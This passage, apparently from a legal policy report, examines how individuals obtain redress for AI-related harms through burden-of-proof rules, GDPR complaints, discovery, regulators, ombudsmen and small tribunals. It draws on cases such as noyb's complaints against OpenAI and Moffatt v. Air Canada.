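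In the United States, the burden of proof shifts most clearly in disparate-impact cases, which challenge a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a job applicant must identify the practice and show its effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. She normally has to identify which part of a hiring process caused the disparity, but if she shows that the parts can't be separated, the court can treat the whole process as one practice, which could help when the employer uses an opaque model.

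Claims of intentional discrimination are harder to prove because the burden of persuasion stays with the applicant. The employer has to give a reason for its decision but does not have to prove that the reason was the true one.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. Applicants can still sue employers, because the right comes from a statute, but they lose a free investigator that could demand the employer's data. People lose more when a federally funded hospital or housing agency scores them with software, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes.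 That left enforcement to the government, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its version of those rules.

The effect of burden shifts is hard to measure. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab found that American employment discrimination claimants won about 15% of federal cases that ended in a judgment between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51% for other claimants. Michael Selmi's separate 2006 study of disparate-impact rulings found that claimants lost most of those cases too. These results show that a burden shift does not make a case easy to win, but they don't show how claimants would have done without one.

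Comparing win rates before and after a rule change can also mislead. When a rule starts to favour claimants, companies settle strong claims that they would once have fought, and lawyers take on weaker ones. The win rate at trial could stay the same while many more people receive money. A useful study would have to follow settlements and abandoned claims as well as judgments, but settlements are usually confidential.

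### The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied that duty to a compensation claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had exposed the data of more than six million people. The court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were suitable, so the victims did not have to investigate its systems. The hack alone did not prove the measures were inadequate.

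The rule would help a user prove a violation if their chatbot conversations leaked. The user would still have to prove damage, and the rule would not raise the €100 that a German court might award.

### Explanations that people can use as evidence

A person can sometimes get evidence without suing. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy, normally free, of the data a company holds about them, which can include their chat history. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions.

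The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company could, for example, tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

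That kind of answer can be strong evidence. If an applicant learns that the same application with a later birth date would have passed, she has much of what she needs for an age discrimination claim. The Court also held that a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. The Austrian woman spent years litigating over a small phone contract to get this ruling, but other people can now rely on it.

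Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some important decisions, including cases where a human made the final choice. It covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. A job applicant has to request the explanation from the employer, as the system's deployer, and the employer may know little about a model it licensed. Because the Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, the right may also be of limited use for now.

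### Discovery in American lawsuits

Once their case survives the company's attempt to have it dismissed, American claimants can demand internal messages and test results, question employees under oath and sometimes inspect the training data.

*The New York Times* and other publishers have gone furthest in forcing disclosure, in their copyright cases against OpenAI. In November 2025 a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant and that users had never agreed to share them. A claimant who needs to measure how often a chatbot makes errors will face the same objection, because that requires other users' conversations as well as their own.

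Access of this kind is expensive. The publishers' experts had to search the training data in a controlled environment, and in late 2024 they said they had to redo a week's work because OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased it. *The Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. Plaintiffs in the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco can share such costs, but a person suing alone over a small claim can't.

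American courts are also more cautious than the new EU directive about punishing missing evidence. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can presume they were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that deletes old models to save storage would probably avoid that presumption.

Companies can also use discovery to demand evidence from the people suing them. OpenAI asked Adam Raine's parents for a list of the people who had attended his memorial service, along with photographs and videos. A company that disputes what caused a death has some reason to ask about a teenager's life, but such requests may lead other families to give up. The EU directive also lets a company request evidence from a claimant, if the company shows that it needs the evidence and the request is proportionate.

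### Presuming that a work was used in training

Writers and artists often cannot prove that a developer copied their work, which is the first step of a copyright claim. A chatbot that summarises a novel in detail may have been trained on the book or on reviews of it. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary lists large datasets and the most heavily used websites, not individual books.

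Legislators have proposed several presumptions to deal with this. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would let a court presume that an AI system had used a work if there were plausible signs of it. The European Parliament called in March 2026 for a similar presumption against developers that fail to meet their transparency duties. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.

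The American proposal is easier to defend, because the developer can avoid the presumption by searching its own records. The French version is riskier for a small developer with poor records. Nearly any work on the public web could plausibly be in a large training set, so that developer might face claims from thousands of owners and have no cheap way to disprove them.

A presumption of copying would also settle only part of a case. An American developer could still argue that training was fair use, as Anthropic did successfully. In Europe, a developer can rely on an exception for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. Some claimants won't need a presumption. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced their lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the judges concluded that the match was too close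 to be a coincidence.

### Trade secrets and mistaken awards

Companies object most strongly to disclosure. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, argued in an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) that the new product liability rules shift the balance against industry, create legal uncertainty and invite abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. Disclosure could seriously harm a developer if a competitor financed a weak claim to see how its model works. But most injured people need accuracy tests and complaint records, not the model itself, and a judge can let experts see sensitive files without giving the claimant copies.

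Mistaken awards are a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 people bring claims like the melanoma case, each with a 75% chance that the defect caused the harm. If courts demand near-certainty, all 1,000 lose, including about 750 who should have won. If courts presume causation and the developer cannot rebut it, all 1,000 win, including about 250 whom the defect did not harm. The presumption leads to fewer mistakes, but at €100,000 a claim, the developer would pay about €25 million for injuries it did not cause.

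A developer with good records can reduce that sum. If it kept the version of the model each person used, it could test their photographs on it and identify many of the 250. This gives the developer a reason to keep old models and logs, which it would not have if the claimant had to prove everything.

The extra liability could still discourage useful products. An app that finds 80 melanomas out of 100 may save many lives, but its developer can owe damages for the 20 it misses and earns nothing extra for the 80 it finds. A small company might withdraw the app even if its users would be worse off without it. This risk is lower under the directive than under a full reversal of the burden of proof, because a missed melanoma does not by itself trigger a presumption.

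In April 2002, China fully reversed the burden of proof for medical claims, so hospitals had to prove both that they had not been careless and that their treatment had not caused the injury. Critics said doctors responded by ordering needless tests to protect themselves. In July 2010, a new law returned the general burden to patients but kept a presumption of fault against hospitals that hid, forged or destroyed medical records.

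## Complaints to regulators

A regulator can often demand a developer's records without a lawsuit, so a person who complains to one usually needs neither a lawyer nor an expert. In the test of whether a claim is worth bringing, this reduces the cost C almost to zero. The award D usually falls almost to zero too, because most regulators cannot order a company to compensate the person who complained. Any other result depends on what the regulator is required to do with the complaint.

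Some regulators must decide each complaint. Others must take complaints into account but need not decide them, and some only collect them as leads for investigations.

| Channel | What the regulator must do | What the person can insist on |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authorities | Decide the complaint | An outcome, and a court challenge to it |
| UK Information Commissioner | Consider it | A reply, but not a ruling on who is right |
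| Market surveillance authorities under the EU's AI Act | Consider it | No specific response under the Act |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Collect it | Nothing |
| US state attorneys general | Collect it, though many offices also contact the company | Usually nothing |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Collect it and forward it | An answer from the company |

### How a privacy complaint moves through Europe

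Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and the company said this was impossible. In April 2024 noyb, the group he founded, complained to Austria's data protection authority. The complaint did not name him, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was about him.

Anyone can bring such a complaint free of charge, normally in their own country. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell the person the outcome. If the company handles data across borders, the authority in the country where it has its main EU base takes the lead. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and many other technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board,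 on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. If the complaint fails, the authority that first received it issues the rejection, so the person can challenge it in a court at home.

Schrems's complaint took almost nine months to reach the people who could examine it. According to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the case, the Austrian authority first tried to settle the matter with OpenAI, then concluded in September 2024 that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases.

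When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, Fortune (2025) reports. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf. By then, an update had let ChatGPT search the web and it no longer called him a murderer, but noyb told AFP that the false information was still in the system, according to Dawn (2025). The case moved to Dublin within months and was still pending in November 2026.

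noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. A decision could matter to many other people, because a company can block one false sentence with a filter and leave the model able to produce another. The authority would have to say whether a filter is enough.

### How complaints usually end

Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many were requests for advice, and 3,385 went on to complaint handling. The Commission concluded 2,569 complaints, about two-thirds of which had arrived before 2025. It also received 315 cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 208, leaving about 400 open. At that rate, it would need roughly two years to clear them even with no new complaints.

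Most cross-border complaints end in a settlement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported 163 such settlements to its European counterparts in 2025. In one case passed on by another country, the Data Protection Commission (2026) reasoned that settlement suits a dispute between a consumer and a service provider when there is an obvious solution. It may satisfy a user who only wants a company to delete her chat history. But Irish law treats a settled complaint as withdrawn, so the authority never decides whether the company broke the law, and other users with the same problem have to file their own complaints.

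Regulators rarely impose fines. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from official figures that 1.3% of cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in one. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, and was 0.26% in Ireland. noyb has an interest in this subject, because it brings complaints to regulators and campaigns for tougher enforcement. It attributes almost 40% of the total value of fines in those years to its own cases.

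The 1.3% figure is fair grounds for criticising authorities that let repeated violations go unpunished, but it is a poor measure of what complainants receive. In Ireland, 42% of complaints in 2025 concerned requests for a copy of personal data, and most of those complainants probably wanted the data more than a fine. An authority with a high rate of fines may also impose very small ones. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025, averaging about €865.

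The table combines those figures on fines with the Irish authority's own count, French complaint numbers from Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, and Portuguese figures from PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

| Country | Received in 2025 | Fines in 2025 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3,385 complaints | 4 | €531 million |
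| France | 20,150 complaints | 84 | €486 million |
| Portugal | 3,201 cases | 2 | €47,000 |

Dividing one column by another does not give a success rate, because many fines come from older complaints or from investigations that began without a complaint. One fine against TikTok also accounts for €530 million of the Irish total.

Chatbots have made it easier to complain to regulators, which has lengthened the queues. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts with the Irish authority in early 2026 were 60% above 2024 levels, and that authorities across Europe largely blame AI-written complaints. The supervisor for the EU's own institutions received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555, but could accept only 133, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026).

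Authorities cannot reject complaints just because a person complains often. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria's authority could not reject as excessive a complaint from a man who had sent 77 in about twenty months, unless it showed that he was abusing the system.

### Changing a product without a ruling

In June 2024 noyb filed eleven complaints over Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. It now lists six as lost and five as pending. But after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed that June to pause the plan, and the pause lasted almost a year. Meta then resumed with clearer notices and a better way for users to object, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

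That August, the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop. These results protected every affected user, whether or not they had heard of noyb. It is hard to tell how much the complaints contributed, since the authority was already dealing with both companies. The agreement with X produced no ruling that would bind other developers.

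### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, began its case against OpenAI without waiting for a complaint. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training, and the Garante suspended the ban.

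The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and had committed several other violations. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. A year later the same court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the entire decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

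It did so because the Garante was no longer the right authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Garante's case was under way, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have handed over everything, because it had not yet made a final decision.

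ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) assumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations against OpenAI. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an academic critique, doubts that it can, because the authority's power depends on OpenAI having an Irish base, and OpenAI had none when it launched. If the authority cannot act, a company could launch without an EU base, set one up once authorities started investigating, and escape punishment for the launch. The judgment does not explain how Ireland would gain power over violations that had already ended. The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

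The Cross-Border Data Forum found no final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch other than Italy's. The emergency ban helped Italian users more than the fine did, because it changed the product within weeks and none of the fine would have gone to them.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Since August 2026, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks whether toys and machines are safe. A GDPR complaint must concern the complainant's own data, but Article 85 of the AI Act doesn't require complainants to be personally affected, so a researcher who finds that a companion app hides that it is software can report it.

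The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and follow its own complaints procedure. But the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision or compensation, and sets no deadline for a reply. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring authorities to tell complainants the outcome and allowing people to take an authority to court. The final Act includes neither right, although national administrative law may provide something similar.

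Many complaints would also have little legal basis for now. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that a political deal in May 2026 moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as toys, to August 2028. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant cannot complain that a developer broke the Act's rules on testing its training data or keeping logs. The Act's bans already apply, including one on most software that reads employees' emotions, as does the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. An applicant who suspects unlawful automated screening will usually do better with a GDPR complaint, which at least entitles her to an outcome.

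Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and they moved at very different speeds. Spain had already created a dedicated AI agency. Denmark gave the main role to its digital government agency and Italy to its cybersecurity agency. Germany's government did not approve a bill until February 2026. Once named, an authority still needs technical staff and a procedure for complaints before it is ready.

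The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 89 of the EU AI Act expressly lets businesses that build on such a model complain about its developer, but it does not mention ordinary users.

### The Federal Trade Commission and intimate deepfakes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks for patterns in complaints that justify an investigation, but it does not resolve individual complaints. It adds them to a database that took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024 and is shared with other law enforcement agencies. When it investigates, the FTC can demand information that no complainant could get alone. In September 2025, for example, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

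Even a successful investigation may not lead to refunds. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's main power to sue in federal court does not let it make companies return money. The agency can still win refunds when a company breaks certain rules, but in an ordinary deception case it must first complete its own slow administrative proceeding.

The Take It Down Act gives individuals a more direct role by letting them request the removal of intimate images of themselves shared without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what the request needs: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith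 that the image was shared without consent, and contact details.

If the platform does nothing, the victim can report it on a website the FTC (2026) launched for such reports. The platform then risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC has also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they appear not to give people the required way to request removal.

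Victims receive none of the penalty and cannot sue the platform under the Act. But a victim's request triggers the platform's duty to remove an image, so a platform that fears the penalty should act before the FTC gets involved. That fear could also lead platforms to remove lawful images. The Act protects a platform that takes down a lawful image in good faith and sets no specific penalty for a false request, so a politician could try to use it to remove an embarrassing but lawful picture.

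### State attorneys general and the financial complaint system

Many state attorneys general forward complaints to the company and ask for a reply, but they usually cannot force it to respond. They achieve more when they investigate. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also agreed to test its models for unfairness, which helps future applicants who would not know to complain. Each state has its own attorney general, so one can act when another or the federal government will not.

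The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's system comes closest to giving each person an answer. The Bureau forwards a complaint to the bank, lender or credit bureau, which normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in harder cases. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm can use the system to press for the specific reasons that American law requires lenders to give. The system doesn't help with complaints against a chatbot developer that offers no financial product.

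The Bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reports. Companies answered nearly all the complaints it forwarded, but only around 1% led to a payment. Far more led to other relief, such as a corrected credit report. The companies classify these outcomes themselves, and the Bureau does not rule on whether a company's answer is right.

In February 2025 the Bureau's new leadership ordered staff to stop work, and in April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees. Courts delayed the dismissals, but according to evidence in the litigation, thousands of complaints went unprocessed, including some from people close to losing their homes. Congress then cut the Bureau's maximum budget by almost half.

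ProPublica reported in early 2026 that Experian, one of the three main credit bureaus, had gone from granting relief in about a fifth of complaints to hardly any. Credit bureaus say that credit-repair firms submit large numbers of mass-produced complaints, which may explain part of the drop. But companies had to answer complaints throughout, so the change suggests that they give better answers when they expect a regulator to check them.

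### Making a regulator act

Under the GDPR, people can sue an authority that has not told them about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months, and they can also challenge its decision. In January 2019 noyb complained in Austria that Spotify did not fully answer people's requests for their data. The complaint passed to Sweden's authority, which is the lead regulator for Spotify. After more than three years without a decision, noyb sued the Swedish authority and won. In June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, or about €5 million.

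A court can usually order an authority to decide a complaint, but not to punish anyone. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority need not fine a company that has already dealt with the problem. The case involved a German savings bank whose employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. British law has kept wording similar to the EU's, but the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the Information Commissioner can close a complaint without deciding whether the company broke the law.

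A new EU regulation should make delays in cross-border GDPR complaints easier to challenge. It gives authorities 12 months to handle simple cases and 15 months for others, with up to 12 more months for complex ones, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* (2025). The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* explains that every complaint will have to end in a decision the person can contest, and that courts hearing a case about an authority's inaction will have to consider the delay. An authority can close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object.

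Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes that the regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027 and does not apply to purely domestic complaints. Schrems and Holmen therefore will not benefit. Schrems's complaint had already passed 27 months, the longest combined limit, in July 2026. Complaining is free, but suing the regulator costs money, so few people will sue without the backing of an organisation such as noyb.

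Americans generally cannot force a regulator to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The same rule applies when the FTC ignores someone's report of a deepfake.

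### Using a regulator's findings to claim damages

GDPR fines go to the state where the proceedings take place, as noyb explains. In November 2022 the Irish authority fined Meta €265 million over the Facebook data leak, but users who wanted compensation still had to sue, including those awarded €100 in Germany.

A regulator's finding can make such a lawsuit cheaper, because claimants can use evidence they could not have afforded to gather. Under EU competition law, courts must accept a final finding by their own country's authority that a company broke the law, so claimants mainly have to prove their loss. The GDPR has no such rule, so a judge can treat an authority's finding as evidence but may disagree with it. Extending the competition rule to privacy and AI would let thousands of people rely on a single investigation, though companies would have more reason to challenge every decision.

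Waiting for a regulator's finding before suing can be risky. A settled complaint produces no finding, and the Rome court annulled the finding against OpenAI. In Germany, most claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the victim learned of the violation, and a complaint to a privacy authority does not normally suspend that deadline. EU law lets people complain and sue at the same time, so it makes sense to check the deadline before leaving a worthwhile claim to a regulator.

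## Ombudsmen, small-claims tribunals and other low-cost bodies

Most regulators cannot order a company to pay the person who complained, but some ombudsmen can. A well-designed ombudsman charges the complainant nothing and doesn't expect her to have a lawyer. Its staff investigate, so she does not have to build the case. The company must take part and, if she accepts the decision, must obey it. Her cost C falls almost to zero while the award D stays the same, so even a £50 claim can be worth bringing.

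### How the Financial Ombudsman Service decides a complaint

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles disputes between customers and banks, insurers and other financial firms. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can close a savings account early without a penalty, and she loses £400. She first complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is unhappy with the answer, she has six months to take the complaint to the service. An investigator collects evidence from both sides, including the bank's record of the chat, and proposes an outcome. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the bank and a court can enforce it. If she rejects it, she can still sue.

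The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. A customer can therefore win against a bank without proving that it was negligent or broke a contract. The service can award up to £455,000 for conduct since April 2019.

Firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service through a compulsory levy, set to raise £86 million in 2026/27, and a fee of £680 per case, which they normally pay whoever wins. Each firm gets a yearly allowance of £2,000, which covers almost three cases. A bank that has used up its allowance would save money by refunding a disputed £400 at once, even if it were certain to win. A single customer can therefore put the same kind of pressure on a firm as mass arbitration does.

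The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases. Excluding motor finance, the service resolved 46% of complaints within three months and 77% within six. Customers won in 30% of cases, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. By comparison, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's study of arbitration found about 400 consumer cases a year in the United States, which has about five times the UK's population.

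The service copes less well when thousands of people have the same complaint and the law is unsettled. It ended the year with 157,990 unresolved cases, including 92,956 that it could not move forward. Most of those were about commission that lenders had paid to car dealers, and were on hold until the courts and the financial regulator settled what lenders owed.

### Claims firms and a narrower test of fairness

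People can use the service without a representative, but claims management companies and law firms brought half of all cases in 2024/25 and can take up to 30% of an award. They paid nothing to file, so they had little reason to check whether a complaint had merit. That year the service received 71,682 complaints about unaffordable lending, mostly from representatives, who later withdrew or abandoned almost half.

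In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten, with £175 refunded if they win. Legal Futures' *Case fees causes collapse in number of law firm complaints to FOS* reports that representatives brought 4,300 cases from July to September 2025, down from 37,100 a year earlier. Outside motor finance, their success rate rose from 25% to 37%, according to the service's *Charging professional representatives*.

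That review concludes that access to justice has not suffered, because people brought 14% more cases themselves. But representatives brought about 78,000 fewer cases, and abandoned or withdrawn ones account for only about 27,000 of the drop. Nobody knows how many of the other people complained on their own. Representatives say they now drop low-value cases, and the fees suggest why. Since April 2026 a large claims firm has paid £80 for a case it wins and £260 for one it loses. If it takes 30% of an award D and wins 37% of its cases, it covers those charges when

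0.37 × (0.3 × D − £80) = 0.63 × £260, which gives D ≈ £1,740

Someone owed £400 will therefore have to complain without a representative. If she can manage that, she is better off, because she keeps the whole award.

Banks also object to the fairness test because, they argue, a firm can follow every rule and still lose. UK Finance's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025), from the banking trade body, warned that delaying reform would add to the cost of compensation and encourage claims firms. The government introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require the ombudsman to find for a firm that had complied with the regulator's rules as the regulator intended them. It would also bar most complaints after ten years. The bill started in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

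The new test would give firms more certainty, but it could greatly affect disputes about AI. If a bank followed the rules but its lending model treated an unusual applicant badly, the ombudsman could no longer uphold her complaint just because the result was unfair. Lord Sikka, a Labour peer, predicted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* (2026) that consumer protection would be among the biggest casualties, because the regulator would settle much of the detail with the industry.

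### AI complaints so far

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a regulator's review in February that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI. Customers may have little to complain about, or they may not know that AI was involved. The service asked the regulator to make firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome and to clarify what records they must keep.

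The ombudsman cannot consider complaints about bad financial advice from an unregulated AI platform. If the customer with the savings account had asked ChatGPT, rather than her bank's chatbot, about the penalty, she could have received the same wrong answer and had no ombudsman to go to. Freshfields describes a recommendation that the regulator study advice-like answers from general-purpose chatbots, which could eventually lead to a wider remit.

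AI has also made complaints easier to make but harder to answer. The service estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited laws and past decisions that did not exist. One kind of submission from claims firms ran to about 200 pages, in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

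### Social media disputes, where the decision does not bind

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, people can ask an independent body, certified by a national regulator, to review a platform's decision to suspend an account, remove a post or leave one up. The user pays nothing or a token fee. The platform pays the body's charges and cannot recover them from a losing user unless she acted in bad faith. The platform must engage with the process in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

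Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within the centre's remit. The centre made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Its staff saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Users choose what to dispute, so this is not the platforms' general error rate. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

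A default win may have no practical effect. Three campaign groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about posts they had reported as hate speech, but the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Results at User Rights, a German dispute body, varied widely by company. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

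Far more people use platforms' own appeal systems. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. An outside body is still useful to someone who has lost an internal appeal, but only if the platform acts on its decisions.

Chatbots mostly fall outside Article 21. It covers online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT is not public. A user banned by OpenAI therefore probably cannot take the ban to a dispute body. A site where people publish chatbot characters may count as a platform. The article also covers AI-generated posts on social media. In March 2026, for example, a media charity disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a video that used AI to fake a newsreader's words. Appeals Centre Europe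 found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April.

### Small tribunals

Jake Moffatt won an AI case in a Canadian tribunal without a lawyer. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

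Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and tribunal fees.

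Moffatt could prove the case cheaply with a screenshot, without having to explain why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada had also deployed the chatbot itself and misinformed its own customer about its own fares, so the tribunal did not have to consider who had built the chatbot. A claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be harder, because the developer could point to its warnings that answers may be wrong and say the user should have checked.

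American users of ChatGPT and Character.AI can go to a small-claims court despite the companies' arbitration clauses. In the EU, a consumer can bring a cross-border claim of up to €5,000 by filling in a standard form. The procedure is mostly written and does not require a lawyer. A French subscriber could use it against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary over a disputed bill.

The US Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022, was meant to give writers and artists a similar option. Filing a claim costs $100 and doesn't require a lawyer, and the board can award up to $30,000. But a defendant can opt out within 60 days of receiving the claim, without giving a reason, and the claimant must then go to federal court or give up. A developer accused of copying one novel has a strong incentive to opt out, because few novelists would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars pursuing the claim in federal court.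 A small business that ignores the notice can lose by default, so the right to opt out mostly benefits companies with good lawyers.

| Body | Cost to the complainant | Most it can award | Whether the company can avoid the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Free | £455,000 | No, if the customer accepts the decision |
| Article 21 dispute bodies | Free or a token fee | No compensation | Yes, by not following the decision |
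| British Columbia's tribunal | C$125 in Moffatt's case, which Air Canada had to repay | C$5,000 for small claims when Moffatt won | No |
| US Copyright Claims Board | $100 | $30,000 | Yes, by opting out |

Congress included the opt-out largely because the Constitution protects the right to a jury trial and limits what bodies other than courts can decide. An American AI ombudsman with binding powers would face the same objection. One way to avoid it is to make the ombudsman's decisions binding only on the company, and to require the company's advance consent as a condition of something it wants, such as a government contract.

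### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

People suggested an ombudsman for technology before ChatGPT existed. *The Office for Responsible Technology* (2018), by the British think tank Doteveryone, proposed a public body to raise standards of complaint handling and help people seek redress. Researchers at Berkeley wanted regulators to appoint someone to investigate complaints about AI, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022).

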